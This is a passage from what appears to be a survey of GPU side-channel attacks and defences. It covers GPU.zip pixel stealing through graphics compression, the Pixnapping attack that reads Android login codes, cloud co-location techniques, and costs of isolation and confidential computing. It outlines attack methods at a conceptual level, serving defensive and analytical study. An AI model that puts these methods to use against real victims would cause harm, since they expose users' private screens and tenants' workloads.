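In the black picture, all the differences are zero. In the noise, red, green and blue need about 8 bits each, or 24 bits per pixel, which is too many. The picture has 125,000 blocks, and the attacker has the GPU write it 40 times. If memory accepts 16 GB/s and nothing else limits the speed, the times are:

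| Secret pixel | Bytes per block | One picture | 40 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 64 | 8 MB | 20 ms |
| White | 128 | 16 MB | 40 ms |

The repetition matters because a browser doesn't draw frames faster than the screen refreshes, usually every 16.7 ms, so any difference between two shorter times would be invisible. On real GPUs, the two times are closer together because drawing also takes arithmetic.

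### How the researchers found the compression

Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues first tested three computers with Intel processors and one with an AMD processor. They had each integrated GPU repeatedly write and read a 3,000 × 3,000 pixel image and measured the memory traffic. On an Intel i7-8700, a black image caused about 525 MB of traffic per frame and a random one 1,063 MB. On an AMD Ryzen 7 4800U, the figures were 9 MB and 1,214 MB. The random image also took longer to draw, 78.1 ms instead of 70.5 ms on the Intel GPU and 37.4 ms instead of 27.9 ms on the AMD one. The researchers monitored the GPUs' clock speeds to make sure these weren't responsible.

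The researchers then traced how an image gets into memory. The graphics software set aside an empty buffer and told the GPU to fill it, which the GPU did with compressed data and without further help from the CPU. On Intel machines, the researchers could read this buffer directly. On the AMD machine, they had to write an operating system module that removed a restriction on CPU access.

Finally, they had the GPU compress images with carefully chosen colours and compared the images with the compressed data until they understood the format. They wrote their own decompression programs for the Intel formats to check the results.

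Compression formats differ between vendors and generations. Intel's 11th generation can store a grey pixel's brightness once instead of separately for red, green and blue, so a grey block with widely varying brightness needs 8 bits per pixel instead of 24 and fits in the compressed size. AMD's GPU works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, stores each pixel's difference from a neighbour, and can shrink four cache lines to one. The GPU also has a special code for a completely black block, so it probably doesn't transfer that block's pixels at all. That would explain why the black image caused only 9 MB of traffic, while a grey gradient that shrank to a quarter of its size caused 314 MB.

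### How a page reads another site

A web page can display another site inside a frame, called an iframe. The browser's same-origin policy stops the outer page from reading the frame's contents, but the page can still apply visual effects to the frame. These include SVG filters, which can blur, recolour or combine images. The attack needs only these filters and an ordinary JavaScript timer, not the WebGPU kernels used in the cache attacks of the previous section.

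1. The malicious page opens the victim site in an iframe. If the browser sends the visitor's cookies, the site appears as it does when the visitor is logged in.
2. Filters isolate one pixel, turn it black or white, and enlarge it.
3. Another filter multiplies the enlarged pixel by noise, and the page stacks many layers of this filter to increase the memory traffic.
4. The page measures how long the frames take to draw. It compares the average with those for black and white pixels of its own, then moves on to the next pixel.

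The page can measure how much of its own data stays in the CPU's last-level cache instead of measuring drawing time. Some integrated GPUs share that cache and leave image data compressed in it, so a black picture displaces less of the page's data than noise does. On the i7-8700, reading a 12 MB buffer took 6 ms when all of it was in the cache and 14 ms when none was.

### Time per pixel and a Wikipedia username

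The researchers tested the attack on nine devices with a checkerboard of 48 × 48 pixels in a frame from another site. These are the results from drawing time, where guessing would be right about half the time:

| GPU | Time per pixel | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Radeon Vega 8 | 0.16 s | 93.4% |
| Intel UHD 630 | 0.5 s | 99.6% |
| Intel UHD 620 (two laptops) | 0.8 to 1 s | 95.6% and 98.3% |
| Intel UHD 770 | 2 s | 93.8% |
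| NVIDIA RTX 2080 Super | 2 s | 99.6% |
| NVIDIA RTX 3060 Laptop | 2 s | 96.9% |
| Apple M1 | 5 s | 96.8% |
| Arm Mali-G78 (Google Pixel 6 phone) | 5 s | 68.6% |

At these speeds, the whole checkerboard takes about six minutes on the AMD GPU and more than three hours on the Apple GPU. The cache measurement worked better on the UHD 770, taking 0.37 seconds per pixel with 96.2% accuracy.

The results for the NVIDIA cards surprised the researchers because these cards have their own memory. The researchers had preliminary evidence that memory traffic on the NVIDIA and Arm GPUs also depended on the pixel's colour, but they didn't work out those vendors' compression formats.

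In a more realistic test, the victim was logged in to Wikipedia, which shows the username at the top of the page, and a YouTube video was playing in another window. The attack recovered the image of the username in 30 minutes on the AMD GPU, with 97.0% of pixels correct, and in 215 minutes on the UHD 630, with 98.3% correct. The victim would have to keep the malicious page open throughout, so the method suits a short piece of text in a known position much better than a whole page.

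### Why constant-time filters don't help

Pixel stealing predates this attack. In 2013, Paul Stone found that some SVG filters ran faster on certain pixel patterns, which let a page tell black from white. Browser makers rewrote the filters to run in constant time, executing the same instructions whatever the pixels look like. This didn't remove every leak. For example, *Pixel Thief* (O'Connell, Aben Sour and colleagues, 2024) attacked the same filters through the CPU's cache.

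Constant-time code can't prevent the compression leak, because the GPU compresses the filter's output. Multiplying by 0 takes the same instructions as multiplying by 1, but 0 produces a black image and 1 produces noise. The filter's programmer can't control how the hardware then compresses these images.

The compression also leaks on Apple's newer processors. *EXAM* (2025) describes a pixel-stealing attack on M-series chips that measures how much of the system-level cache the GPU's image data occupies. It works despite constant-time filters and a security fix from 2023.

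### Which browsers were exposed?

According to the *GPU.zip* website, Chrome was vulnerable because it loaded frames from other sites with the visitor's cookies, allowed SVG filters on those frames, and used the GPU to draw them. Firefox and Safari did not do all three.

A website can protect its visitors by blocking other sites from embedding its pages in frames. Most sites with sensitive information already did this in 2023, but Wikipedia did not.

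The researchers told AMD, Apple, Arm, Intel, NVIDIA, Qualcomm and Google about the leak in March 2023. Most GPU vendors declined to act. One said the side channel was outside its threat model, and another said software should deal with it. By September 2023, no GPU vendor had promised a fix, and Google was still deciding what to do about Chrome. The vendors' position had not changed by October 2025, according to iTnews' *"Pixnapping" vulnerability lets Android apps steal 2FA codes in 30 seconds*. Browsers have since made the attack much harder by restricting iframes and cookies from other sites, as InfoQ (2025) explains, but the GPUs still compress images the same way.

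Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues think switching compression off entirely is unrealistic because screens keep needing more memory bandwidth. They would rather let software mark images that the GPU must not compress. Intel's GPUs already leave images in one memory layout uncompressed, but software can't count on this because a later GPU or update might change it.

### From web pages to Android apps

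Restrictions on iframes don't help if the attacker can put another program's pixels on the screen in some other way. Wang, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues showed in *Pixnapping* (2025) that an Android app can do this. The user has to install and open the malicious app, but it needs no special permissions.

1. The app sends an intent, an Android message that can ask another app to open a particular screen. The other app then draws its private information as usual.
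2. The malicious app puts its own windows on top. One is opaque except for a single transparent point over the target pixel, and another enlarges that pixel with a strong blur, as Kaspersky's *Pixnapping vulnerability* describes.
3. More semi-transparent windows make the drawing time depend on the pixel's colour. The app measures that time and decides whether the pixel is white.

Apps can't easily avoid this attack. The researchers examined 96,783 apps from Google's store, and every one had at least one screen that another app could open (unwire.hk, 2025). The attack also works on websites, because the malicious app can open them in the phone's browser without an iframe. But it can only steal what appears on the screen, so it can't get the secret key that a login app uses to calculate codes but never displays.

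The researchers tested Google's Pixel 6, 7, 8 and 9 and Samsung's Galaxy S25, running Android 13 to 16. They traced the timing differences to compression on the Google phones but did not investigate the cause on the Samsung phone.

### Reading a login code in 30 seconds

Google Authenticator shows six-digit codes that change every 30 seconds. At several seconds per pixel, an attacker could not read a whole code in time. The researchers therefore measured only four pixels per digit, which are enough to tell the ten digits apart in the app's font. They also reduced the number of measurements per pixel from the 34 or 64 used in earlier attacks to 16, and the pause between pixels from 1.5 seconds to 70 milliseconds. The attacking app started each attempt just as a new code appeared.

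Goodin (2025), in *Hackers can steal 2FA codes and private messages from Android phones*, gives the results for 100 codes on each phone:

| Phone | Complete codes recovered | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 6 | 73% | 14.3 s |
| Pixel 7 | 53% | 25.8 s |
| Pixel 8 | 29% | 24.9 s |
| Pixel 9 | 53% | 25.3 s |

A code requires 24 pixel readings, so even a low error rate per pixel makes many recovered codes wrong. If every reading had to be right and errors were independent, the Pixel 6 result would correspond to about 98.7% accuracy per pixel and the Pixel 8 result to about 95%. On the Galaxy S25, noise prevented the researchers from recovering any code in time.

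An attacker who gets a code on the Pixel 7, 8 or 9 has about five seconds left to use it and also needs the victim's password. This is still a serious failure, because the code is meant to protect the account when someone has stolen the password.

The researchers also stole messages, a Venmo account balance and entries from a user's location history in Google Maps. Longer texts take far more time to steal. An email in Gmail had to stay at the top of the inbox for 10 to 25 hours for the attack to read it.

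### Google's patches

The researchers reported Pixnapping to Google in February 2025, and Google rated it "high severity" in April. On September 2, Google released a patch that limits how many windows an app can blur. Two days later, the researchers had a workaround. The Hacker News' *Pixnapping Android Flaw* (2025) describes it as a change to the attack's timing. Google acknowledged that the patch was partial and promised another in its December bulletin. It said it had seen no sign of anyone using the attack outside research.

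It isn't clear whether Google delivered the second patch. The vulnerability's catalogue number, CVE-2025-48561, does not appear in Google's December *Android Security Bulletin* (2025), including its revisions up to March 2026, or in the December *Pixel Update Bulletin* (2025). Google may have included the fix under another number or released it at another time. The researchers have published their code, so others can test current phones.

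### Compression in data-centre GPUs

*GPU.zip* and *Pixnapping* tested only graphics workloads on phones, laptops and desktop computers, so they provide no evidence that compression leaks information between compute workloads on a data-centre GPU.

Both attacks would be hard to extend to a shared server. They rely on the attacker being able to apply graphics operations to the victim's pixels, which turns one secret bit into many megabytes of extra traffic. A cloud customer can't apply such operations to another customer's neural network. If the GPU compressed the network's data automatically, an attacker might be able to measure the total traffic, but that would at best show how compressible the data was as a whole. To learn a particular weight or word, the attacker would need to make the victim's own program amplify its effect on traffic.

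## Which general defences exist, and what do they cost?

The most reliable defence is to stop sharing hardware, but this leaves a lot of expensive capacity unused. Operators who keep sharing can hide the signal, make it harder to measure, or watch for attackers. These defences are often cheaper, but each leaves some channels open. NVIDIA offers confidential computing, which encrypts data on its way to and from the GPU. In the August 2025 driver release, it protected customers from each other by giving each one a whole GPU.

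### Renting whole GPUs or servers

If each customer has a whole GPU and nobody else can reach its memory over NVLink, the channels inside the GPU disappear, because an attacker can't fill the caches or TLBs of a GPU it has no access to.

Isolating workloads leaves capacity unused, because machine-learning programs often use only part of a GPU (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024, *Guardian*). Suppose an operator rents A100s at $2 an hour to run 12 small jobs, each of which can use a seventh of a GPU's SMs and needs 6 GB of its 40 GB of memory. MIG allocates memory in 5 GB slices, so each job takes two of the eight slices and only four jobs fit on a GPU. Six fit under MPS, which doesn't divide the memory into slices. The 12 jobs therefore need three GPUs under MIG, at $6 an hour, and two under MPS, at $4 an hour.

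| Arrangement | Jobs per GPU | GPUs needed | SMs in use | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One job per GPU | 1 | 12 | 14% | $24 |
| MIG | 4 | 3 | 57% | $6 |
| MPS | 6 | 2 | 86% | $4 |

In this example, exclusive GPUs cost six times as much as the least secure arrangement, and MIG costs 1.5 times as much. The difference would be larger if the jobs were often idle. But exclusive use adds no cost for a model that fills a whole GPU.

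An operator can keep most of the savings from sharing GPUs by running only one customer's programs on each GPU. This stops other customers from spying on those programs, but it doesn't stop a malicious program the customer has installed, such as the database in the earlier covert-channel example.

A customer with exclusive use of a GPU may still share the host computer, so a neighbour may be able to detect transfers to host memory. Renting the whole server removes that channel too. But a customer who runs only one of the small jobs above on an eight-GPU server uses less than 2% of its SMs.

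Dividing a GPU protects only the parts the designers separate, and the first generation of MIG left a TLB shared. Software can sometimes help with the parts that remain shared. *TLB-pilot* (Di, Hu and colleagues, 2022) proposed a scheduler that accounts for the hardware's layout to reduce contention for TLBs.

### Hiding the signal

**Fixed turns** all have the same length, so a spy learns nothing from how long it waits. Suppose two programs take turns of up to 2 ms, but one has only 0.5 ms of work each time. Normally, the busier program runs for 2 ms out of every 2.5, or 80% of the time. With fixed turns, it runs for 2 ms out of every 4, so it gets 37.5% less work done, and the GPU sits idle for 1.5 ms in each round. If both programs always have enough work to fill their turns, fixed turns barely slow them down.

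Flushing the L2 cache at each switch between programs hides which lines the last program displaced. An A10 can read about 600 GB/s from device memory, so refilling its 6 MB cache takes at least 10 microseconds, or 0.5% of a 2 ms turn. The actual slowdown depends on how much of its old data a program would have reused, and is very small if its neighbour usually displaces everything anyway. Flushing can't protect programs that run at the same time, as under MPS.

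With **constant traffic**, a program sends dummy data or does dummy work so that its activity always looks the same. This can add a lot of computation for a language model. At the 0.06 seconds per token that Gu and colleagues measured, a 31-token answer takes about 1.9 seconds to generate. To hide its length among answers of up to 256 tokens, the model would have to keep working for 15.4 seconds. The user could still read the answer on time, but the GPU would do about eight times as much work.

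**Merged kernels.** Running fewer, longer kernels can make a program faster, unlike the other ways of hiding the signal. Gu and colleagues note that other researchers have proposed merging kernels for that reason. The drawback is mainly the programming time it takes.

### Clocks and counters

Restricting performance counters stops the attacks that read them, and browsers also limit the precision of their timers. Coarser clocks help more against attacks that measure shorter delays. The barrier attack on MIG measures a delay of 11 cycles, or several nanoseconds, while TIMESLICE-SANDWICH measures turns of around a millisecond, about 100,000 times as long. A cloud customer could time those turns with an ordinary CPU clock, so making the GPU's clocks less precise would do little to prevent it.

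For short delays, an attacker may be able to build a clock from a counting thread, as Giner and colleagues did in the browser.

### Separating programs only when they conflict

*GPUGuard* (2019) lets programs run on a GPU at the same time until it detects suspicious contention between them. It detects this with a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, and then separates the programs with a scheme called Tangram. According to the dissertation *Security of Graphics Processing Units (GPUs) in Heterogeneous Systems*, Tangram can separate programs at different levels of the hardware, so that they keep sharing where it is safe. For example, two programs that contend inside an SM might move to different SMs but continue to share other parts of the GPU.

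In tests, the detector caught every case of contention, with a false positive rate of 8.5%. The defence added 8% to 23% to running time during an attack and nothing when the detector found no attack. Even while active, it was 69% to 96% faster than making programs take turns.

The false positives matter because attacks are presumably rare. If one pair of programs in 1,000 is a real sender and receiver, the detector will flag that pair and about 85 harmless ones, so nearly 99% of its alarms will be false. An operator couldn't reasonably shut down every flagged program. Separating the programs in each flagged pair is much more acceptable, because if that slowed each flagged pair by 23%, the average slowdown across all 1,000 pairs would be only about 2%.

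The dissertation presents GPUGuard as a change to the GPU's architecture, so operators would need manufacturers to build it in. GPUGuard also predates many of the attacks described here, including the one that uses memory barriers. Its perfect detection rate may not apply to a spy that causes little contention itself.

### Checking that a kernel behaves normally

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses side-channel signals for defence. It records how a trusted kernel normally behaves, including how many instructions it executes and how much memory it reads and writes, then compares later runs with this record.

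ShadowScope divides a program into segments, such as single kernels, and checks each one separately, because other work on the GPU can stretch or shift parts of a whole-program recording and make it unreliable. It runs a small marker kernel before and after each segment. The marker uses a type of atomic operation that is rare in ordinary kernels, so it stands out in the counter readings. In AlexNet, an image classifier, the markers showed where each layer began and ended.

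The researchers tested the system on a V100 and an RTX 4060 against four kinds of attack:

- buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory
- "mind-control" attacks, which corrupt a machine-learning program's kernels
- Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory
- attacks that slow the victim down

In the best cases, ShadowScope detected every attack without false alarms. All four attacks change what the victim computes or how fast it runs, whereas a spy usually tries not to disturb the victim. The attack on AI agents' approval rules tripled the victim's response time, so ShadowScope might detect a similar attack. It would be much less likely to detect the attack on sparse attention, which slowed the victim by less than 8%, or a spy on another GPU that didn't slow the victim at all.

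ShadowScope also depends on performance counters, which operators often block. It can read them only for kernels in its own context, so it can't inspect a neighbour directly. Almusaddar and colleagues designed a version that does the checks inside the GPU, which avoids exposing the counters to software. This version slowed programs by 4.6% on average, but it requires new hardware.

### What confidential computing encrypts

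Confidential computing protects a customer's data from whoever runs the server. The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the CPU encrypts that machine's memory so that the host's software can't read it. NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with the Hopper generation. Before sending data, the customer can check a signed report that the GPU is genuine and runs the expected firmware.

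Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain how data reaches the GPU:

1. The virtual machine encrypts the data and places it in a bounce buffer, a part of host memory that the host can also read.
2. The GPU copies the encrypted data from the buffer, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it.
3. The GPU processes the data, encrypts the results, and returns them the same way.

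Access controls protect data inside the GPU. According to Microsoft's *Confidential Computing* (2024), firewalls stop the CPU and other GPUs from reading the protected part of GPU memory. Blackwell encrypts traffic between GPUs over NVLink, but Hopper does not. Confidential mode also switches off the performance counters and a debugging port, and limits remote-management tools to basic information about the card's health. A separate developer mode switches the counters back on.

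Encryption hides the content of data, but not the size or timing of transfers. NVIDIA uses AES-GCM, whose output is as long as its input apart from a short tag. An 8 MB transfer therefore stays about 8 MB and can still delay a neighbour behind the same PCIe switch. The host can measure size and timing even more easily, because it can observe the bounce buffer directly. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, lists side-channel leakage during text generation among the open problems.

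### NVIDIA's claims about caches and TLBs

Gu and colleagues cite Nertney's 2023 white paper for both the TLB fix in Hopper and NVIDIA's claim that confidential computing prevents cache attacks. But the white paper's section on side-channel attacks discusses only remote management and debugging access, and the next section covers counters. Nertney does not explain there how the GPU protects its caches or TLBs from another workload.

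Outside researchers struggle to check such claims. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) cites the lack of public specifications and the closed design of NVIDIA's system.

The claims are easy to accept when one customer has the whole GPU, because there are no other customers' cache lines or TLB entries to displace. They matter much more when several customers share it.

In 2023, Nertney wrote that every H100 would support confidential computing for a single GPU, several GPUs or part of a GPU. The 2025 edition lists only the whole-GPU arrangements. NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for the August driver don't list MIG among the supported modes either. According to the notes, MPS doesn't work with confidential computing, though a later release might add support. In *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user tried to combine the two and got a message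 that MIG was unsupported, although NVIDIA advertises the combination.

### Attacks that confidential mode happens to block

Confidential mode also removes several ordinary features, and some earlier attacks relied on them:

| Attack | Feature it used | In confidential mode, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-based attacks | Performance counters | Disabled |
| TIMESLICE-SANDWICH | CUDA's event timing | Unsupported, but may return |
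| TLB attack under vGPU | Memory imported from Vulkan | Incompatible |
| Spying through host memory | Direct reads of host memory by GPU threads | Blocked |

These restrictions apply only to programs running in confidential mode. An H100 server can have some GPUs in confidential mode and others in normal mode, so a spy on a normal GPU could still read host memory directly. Even a spy in confidential mode might be able to detect a busy PCIe connection by timing its own encrypted copies.

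### What confidential computing costs

In its own benchmarks, NVIDIA found that language-model inference ran at 98% of its normal speed in the best case. Most of the extra work is in encrypting and copying data, so a model that stays in GPU memory should slow down only a little, while one that keeps fetching weights from host memory would be slowed by encryption each time. Forough and colleagues still consider the overhead for large language models an open problem.

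According to NVIDIA, confidential mode also doesn't support sharing data between CUDA and graphics programs, or letting a network card access GPU memory directly. For small jobs, the biggest drawback may be the loss of MPS and MIG, because each job then needs a whole GPU, as in the first row of the table of 12 jobs.

### Advice for operators

NVIDIA has recommended MIG or confidential computing for very sensitive work. Operators have to choose one as long as they can't combine the two. MIG is cheaper for small jobs, while confidential computing also protects the data from the operator.

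Many operators use Kubernetes, software that assigns programs to servers. NVIDIA's 2026 *Release Notes* for running confidential containers under Kubernetes require every GPU on a server to be in confidential mode, so a spy cannot use a GPU in normal mode on the same server. A virtual machine that uses more than one GPU must have all the GPUs in the server, so no other customer can use a GPU there.

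Customers who need only one GPU get less separation. Since August 2025, NVIDIA's driver has allowed several confidential virtual machines on one Hopper server, each with its own GPU. Their data is encrypted, but they may still share a PCIe switch or a memory controller. To close those channels too, an operator has to separate the customers' memory traffic or give each customer a whole server.

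## How far do the laboratory results carry over to real servers?

The leaks should carry over to real servers, because clouds use the same types of GPU as laboratories. It is much less certain that an attacker could exploit them against a chosen victim. In most experiments, the researchers themselves put the attacker next to the victim, and the classifier's short list of possible answers always included the right one. The researchers also usually trained the classifier on the same type of machine they attacked.

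### Finding the victim

Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker already has a virtual machine on the victim's GPU. Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) note in *Bit of a Close Talker* that most side-channel research starts at this point. A real attacker first has to learn how the cloud assigns programs to machines, launch their own programs, and check whether one is running on the victim's machine.

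The best evidence on these earlier steps comes from CPUs. *Everywhere All at Once* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) studied Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in containers and starts more copies when demand rises. Google hides the identity of the physical machines, but a program can read a processor counter that starts at zero when the machine boots and rises at a fixed rate. If the counter runs at 2 GHz and reads 1.728 × 10¹⁵, the machine booted 864,000 seconds (ten days) ago. Two containers with the same processor type and the same boot time, to the second, are probably on the same machine.

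The researchers used this to find that Cloud Run spreads a program's copies over many machines when demand surges, and an attacker can cause such a surge for their own program. In three US data centres, the attacker always shared a machine with at least one copy of the victim's program, and shared machines with 61% to 100% of its copies. The researchers counted at least 1,702 machines in the largest data centre, and their strategy put copies of the attacker's program on 904 machines at once for about $23. Google classified the findings as an abuse risk and passed them to its Trust & Safety team.

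*Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (2024), by the same researchers, describes a complete attack on Cloud Run. Despite noise from other customers, the attack used the CPU's last-level cache to extract secret information from another customer's flawed version of ECDSA, a digital-signature method. Shao and colleagues also got programs from different accounts onto the same machine in Microsoft's Azure Functions. The problem also affects ordinary virtual machines. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds* (2015) tested them at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and found that attempts to share a machine with a victim succeeded ten times as often as under a secure placement policy.

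None of the researchers in these studies tried to get onto the same GPU as a chosen victim. On many cloud GPUs this would be impossible anyway, because one customer rents the whole GPU. Providers that offer shared GPUs include Azure (NVadsA10 v5 machines), Alibaba (sgn and vgn families), Tencent (GNV4v rendering machines) and Vultr. In the 2023 TLB experiment on Puzl Cloud, the researchers got three of their own accounts onto one A100, which is easier than getting onto the same GPU as a stranger.

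In a cloud that assigned customers at random to 1,000 shared GPUs, an attacker who rented a share of each of 50 GPUs would have a 5% chance of sharing one with a particular victim. If the attacker kept giving up those shares and renting new ones, the chance would pass 50% after 14 rounds. Real clouds don't assign customers at random, and the Cloud Run study shows that an attacker may be able to exploit the pattern of assignments.

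The strongest GPU evidence from a public cloud is the Blender attack in *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025), which ran on Google's V100 servers. The attack identified the character a victim was rendering in another virtual machine with an F1 score above 88%, compared with 91.56% when both programs ran in the same virtual machine. From a separate virtual machine, the attacker couldn't slow the victim's transfers, so the attack relied entirely on NVLink counters. To read them, the attacker installed an older driver in their own virtual machine, which the large clouds allow. The researchers assumed that NVLink connected the two customers' GPUs, so the attack doesn't show how to find a particular victim.

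### Short lists and false alarms

Most classifiers in this literature choose among 10 to 200 known items, a setup called a closed-world test. In a real cloud, most programs won't be on the list, and the one the attacker is looking for may be rare.

Suppose an attacker is looking for one particular model and records 20,000 traces, of which 1 in 200 comes from that model. The classifier recognises the model 94% of the time and wrongly reports it in 1% of the other traces. It then catches 94 of the 100 real cases but also raises 199 false alarms, so only 94 of its 293 alarms, or about 32%, are right. In general, if p is the share of traces that come from the target, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

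share of alarms that are right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Real cases caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 94 | About 60 | 61% |
| 1% | 94 | 199 | 32% |
| 5% | 94 | 995 | 9% |

The first row is close to what Kim and colleagues achieved with 20 networks. Their precision and recall imply that the classifier wrongly gave each label to about 0.3% of the traces from the other 19 networks. The last row is what to expect if the other traces come from programs the classifier has never seen. It has to give each of those traces one of its 20 labels, so each label gets 5% of them on average.

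An attacker can improve these odds by recording the same victim twice and counting a match only when both recordings trigger an alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and independent errors, about 98% of these matches would be correct. But if an unlisted program resembles the target, it will probably resemble it in every recording, so repeating the measurement won't help.

A better test includes items outside the list, as Ferguson and colleagues did when they added 5,000 other websites to their list of 100. Base rates matter less when the attacker already knows a lot about the victim. For example, an attacker who knows that a company runs one of five open models has good reason to consider only those five.

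### Training on one machine and attacking another

An attacker can't usually train a classifier on the victim's own machine. Several studies tested how much accuracy this costs:

| What changed after training | Same conditions | After the change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | 92.3% | 91% | Jin and colleagues |
| Computer and brand of card, same GPU model | 98.4% to 99.0% | 97.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
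| Computer, driver and CUDA version, same type of GPU | 93.7% (F1) | 72% | Nazaraliyev and colleagues |
| GPU model, same generation | 100% | 71.4% and 74.6% | Anwar and colleagues |
| Machine-learning framework | 100% | At most 64.1% | Anwar and colleagues |

Changing only the computer makes little difference, but changing the software or GPU model reduces accuracy a lot. The attacker can deal with the GPU difference by training on a rented machine, because clouds offer standard machines to anyone. Matching the victim's software is harder because the attacker may not be able to see it. Kim and colleagues' tests with background programs showed that the amount of other work on the GPU also has to match.

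Many papers test several GPUs but train a new classifier for each. This shows that the method works on different hardware, but not that a classifier trained on one GPU works on another. For example, Motta (2026) tested 30 models on three gaming cards from different generations. When retrained on each card, the classifier identified a model's category with an F1 score above 0.90. Scores for individual models ranged from 0.63, for models with similar structures, to 0.96. Gu and colleagues found the barrier delay on both the H100 and the H200, but they report fingerprinting scores only for the H100.

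### How carefully do researchers measure?

In *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (September 2026), Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer reviewed 83 papers on attacks that exploit processor hardware. The papers appeared at eight leading security and computer-architecture conferences between 2014 and 2024. The reviewers checked each one for 19 flaws and found an average of 5.72 per paper, counting partial ones. They were lenient in doubtful cases, and they didn't criticise a paper for testing one machine if it made no claims about others.

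The most common flaw was unfair comparison, found in 67% of the 52 papers where this could be judged, usually because they compared raw figures from different hardware or under different assumptions. About half of all the papers came with no usable code. Among the papers where noise was relevant, 37% didn't measure its effect and another 26% measured it only in part. About 17% tested their attacks only in highly controlled or simplified conditions.

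Nine of the papers tested separate GPUs and three tested integrated ones. The papers cover many of the attacks described here, such as the 2017 covert channels, the 2018 counter attacks, Invalidate+Compare and the TLB channel between MIG instances. The article doesn't score papers individually, so its average is weak evidence about any one of them. It also doesn't cover the 2026 attacks, some of which avoid common flaws. Gu and colleagues tested four GPU models, several drivers and competing workloads, and Jin and colleagues published their code.

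The review also found that papers define error rates differently, which affects comparisons of covert channels. Suppose a sender transmits 1010101010 and the receiver misses the first bit but picks up an extra 1 at the end, so it records 0101010101. All ten bits are wrong when compared position by position, but a paper that counts insertions and deletions would report an error rate of 20%, because there was only one of each.

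Fayolle and colleagues also question the habit of attacking old, table-based versions of AES, whose weakness developers have known about for years. The browser attack and Han and Talbot's experiments both targeted this kind of AES. Their success shows how precise the measurements are, but it doesn't mean well-written modern encryption is at risk. Fayolle and colleagues would prefer papers to state the smallest unit an attack can distinguish, such as one cache set, and how often it can take a measurement.

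### A model's design and its weights

Papers sometimes describe an attack as stealing or recovering a model when it revealed only the model's architecture. For example, Song and colleagues write that *Leaky DNN* stole a model, but according to Kim and colleagues, that attack inferred the hyperparameters of three types of network during training. Kim and colleagues call their own attack "model recovery", but it identifies which of 20 known architectures a model uses.

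A network's parameters, which are mostly weights, usually cost far more to produce than its architecture. An attacker who learns that a layer has 784 inputs and 512 neurons knows that it has 401,408 weights but doesn't know any of their values.

None of the GPU side-channel attacks described here recovered trained weights. The earliest revealed the size of a single layer. Later ones revealed a sequence of layers, identified a known architecture, or counted a language model's tokens. The attacks on sparse attention and mixture-of-experts models recovered parts of prompts and answers, which may be more sensitive than the architecture.

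In an ordinary dense network, the GPU does the same work whatever the weights are, so EZClone still recognised every architecture after the researchers changed the weights. This makes an architecture easier to identify, but it suggests that the measurements contain little information about the weights.

Knowing the architecture can still help an attacker. An attacker who identifies the victim's model as a particular open model can download its weights, though the download won't include changes from any further training the victim has done on private data. Gu and colleagues add that an attacker could choose inputs that exploit a particular model's known weaknesses. Some services pick a model to suit each request, so the choice of model may reveal something about the request.

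A covert channel can carry a model's weights only if the sender can already read them. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 GB. Sending it would take about 49 minutes through the fastest channel within one GPU, and more than two and a half years through the barrier channel between MIG instances.

### Is a coarse leak a security problem?

Vendors have argued that these leaks reveal too little to matter or would be hard to exploit. NVIDIA, for instance, called the Grace Hopper leaks coarse. *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reports that cloud companies also doubt that attackers can share hardware with their victims and overcome the noise.

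Much of the evidence supports the vendors' view of the harm to a typical customer. Most attacks identify an item from a short list, and a server that processes many users' requests together would obscure much of what the language-model attacks measure. Kim and colleagues write that they aimed to expose a new source of leakage, not to build a more powerful attack. But the Cloud Run experiments weaken the vendors' argument about placement and noise, at least for CPUs, and some attacks recovered text, so not all leaks are coarse.

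Researchers also argue that isolation should work as advertised. Gu and colleagues point out that NVIDIA presents MIG as part of the basis for its confidential computing, so a leak between instances matters even if the first attack to use it is limited. A reliable covert channel is enough to show that one instance can affect another, even without a realistic list of candidates or a way to find a victim. Researchers have built several such channels between MIG instances.

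The strength of each argument therefore depends on what the vendor promised. The measurements contradict NVIDIA's promise that one MIG client can't affect another's work. NVIDIA makes no such promise for MPS, so an operator who runs strangers' workloads together under MPS can't blame NVIDIA for leaks between them.
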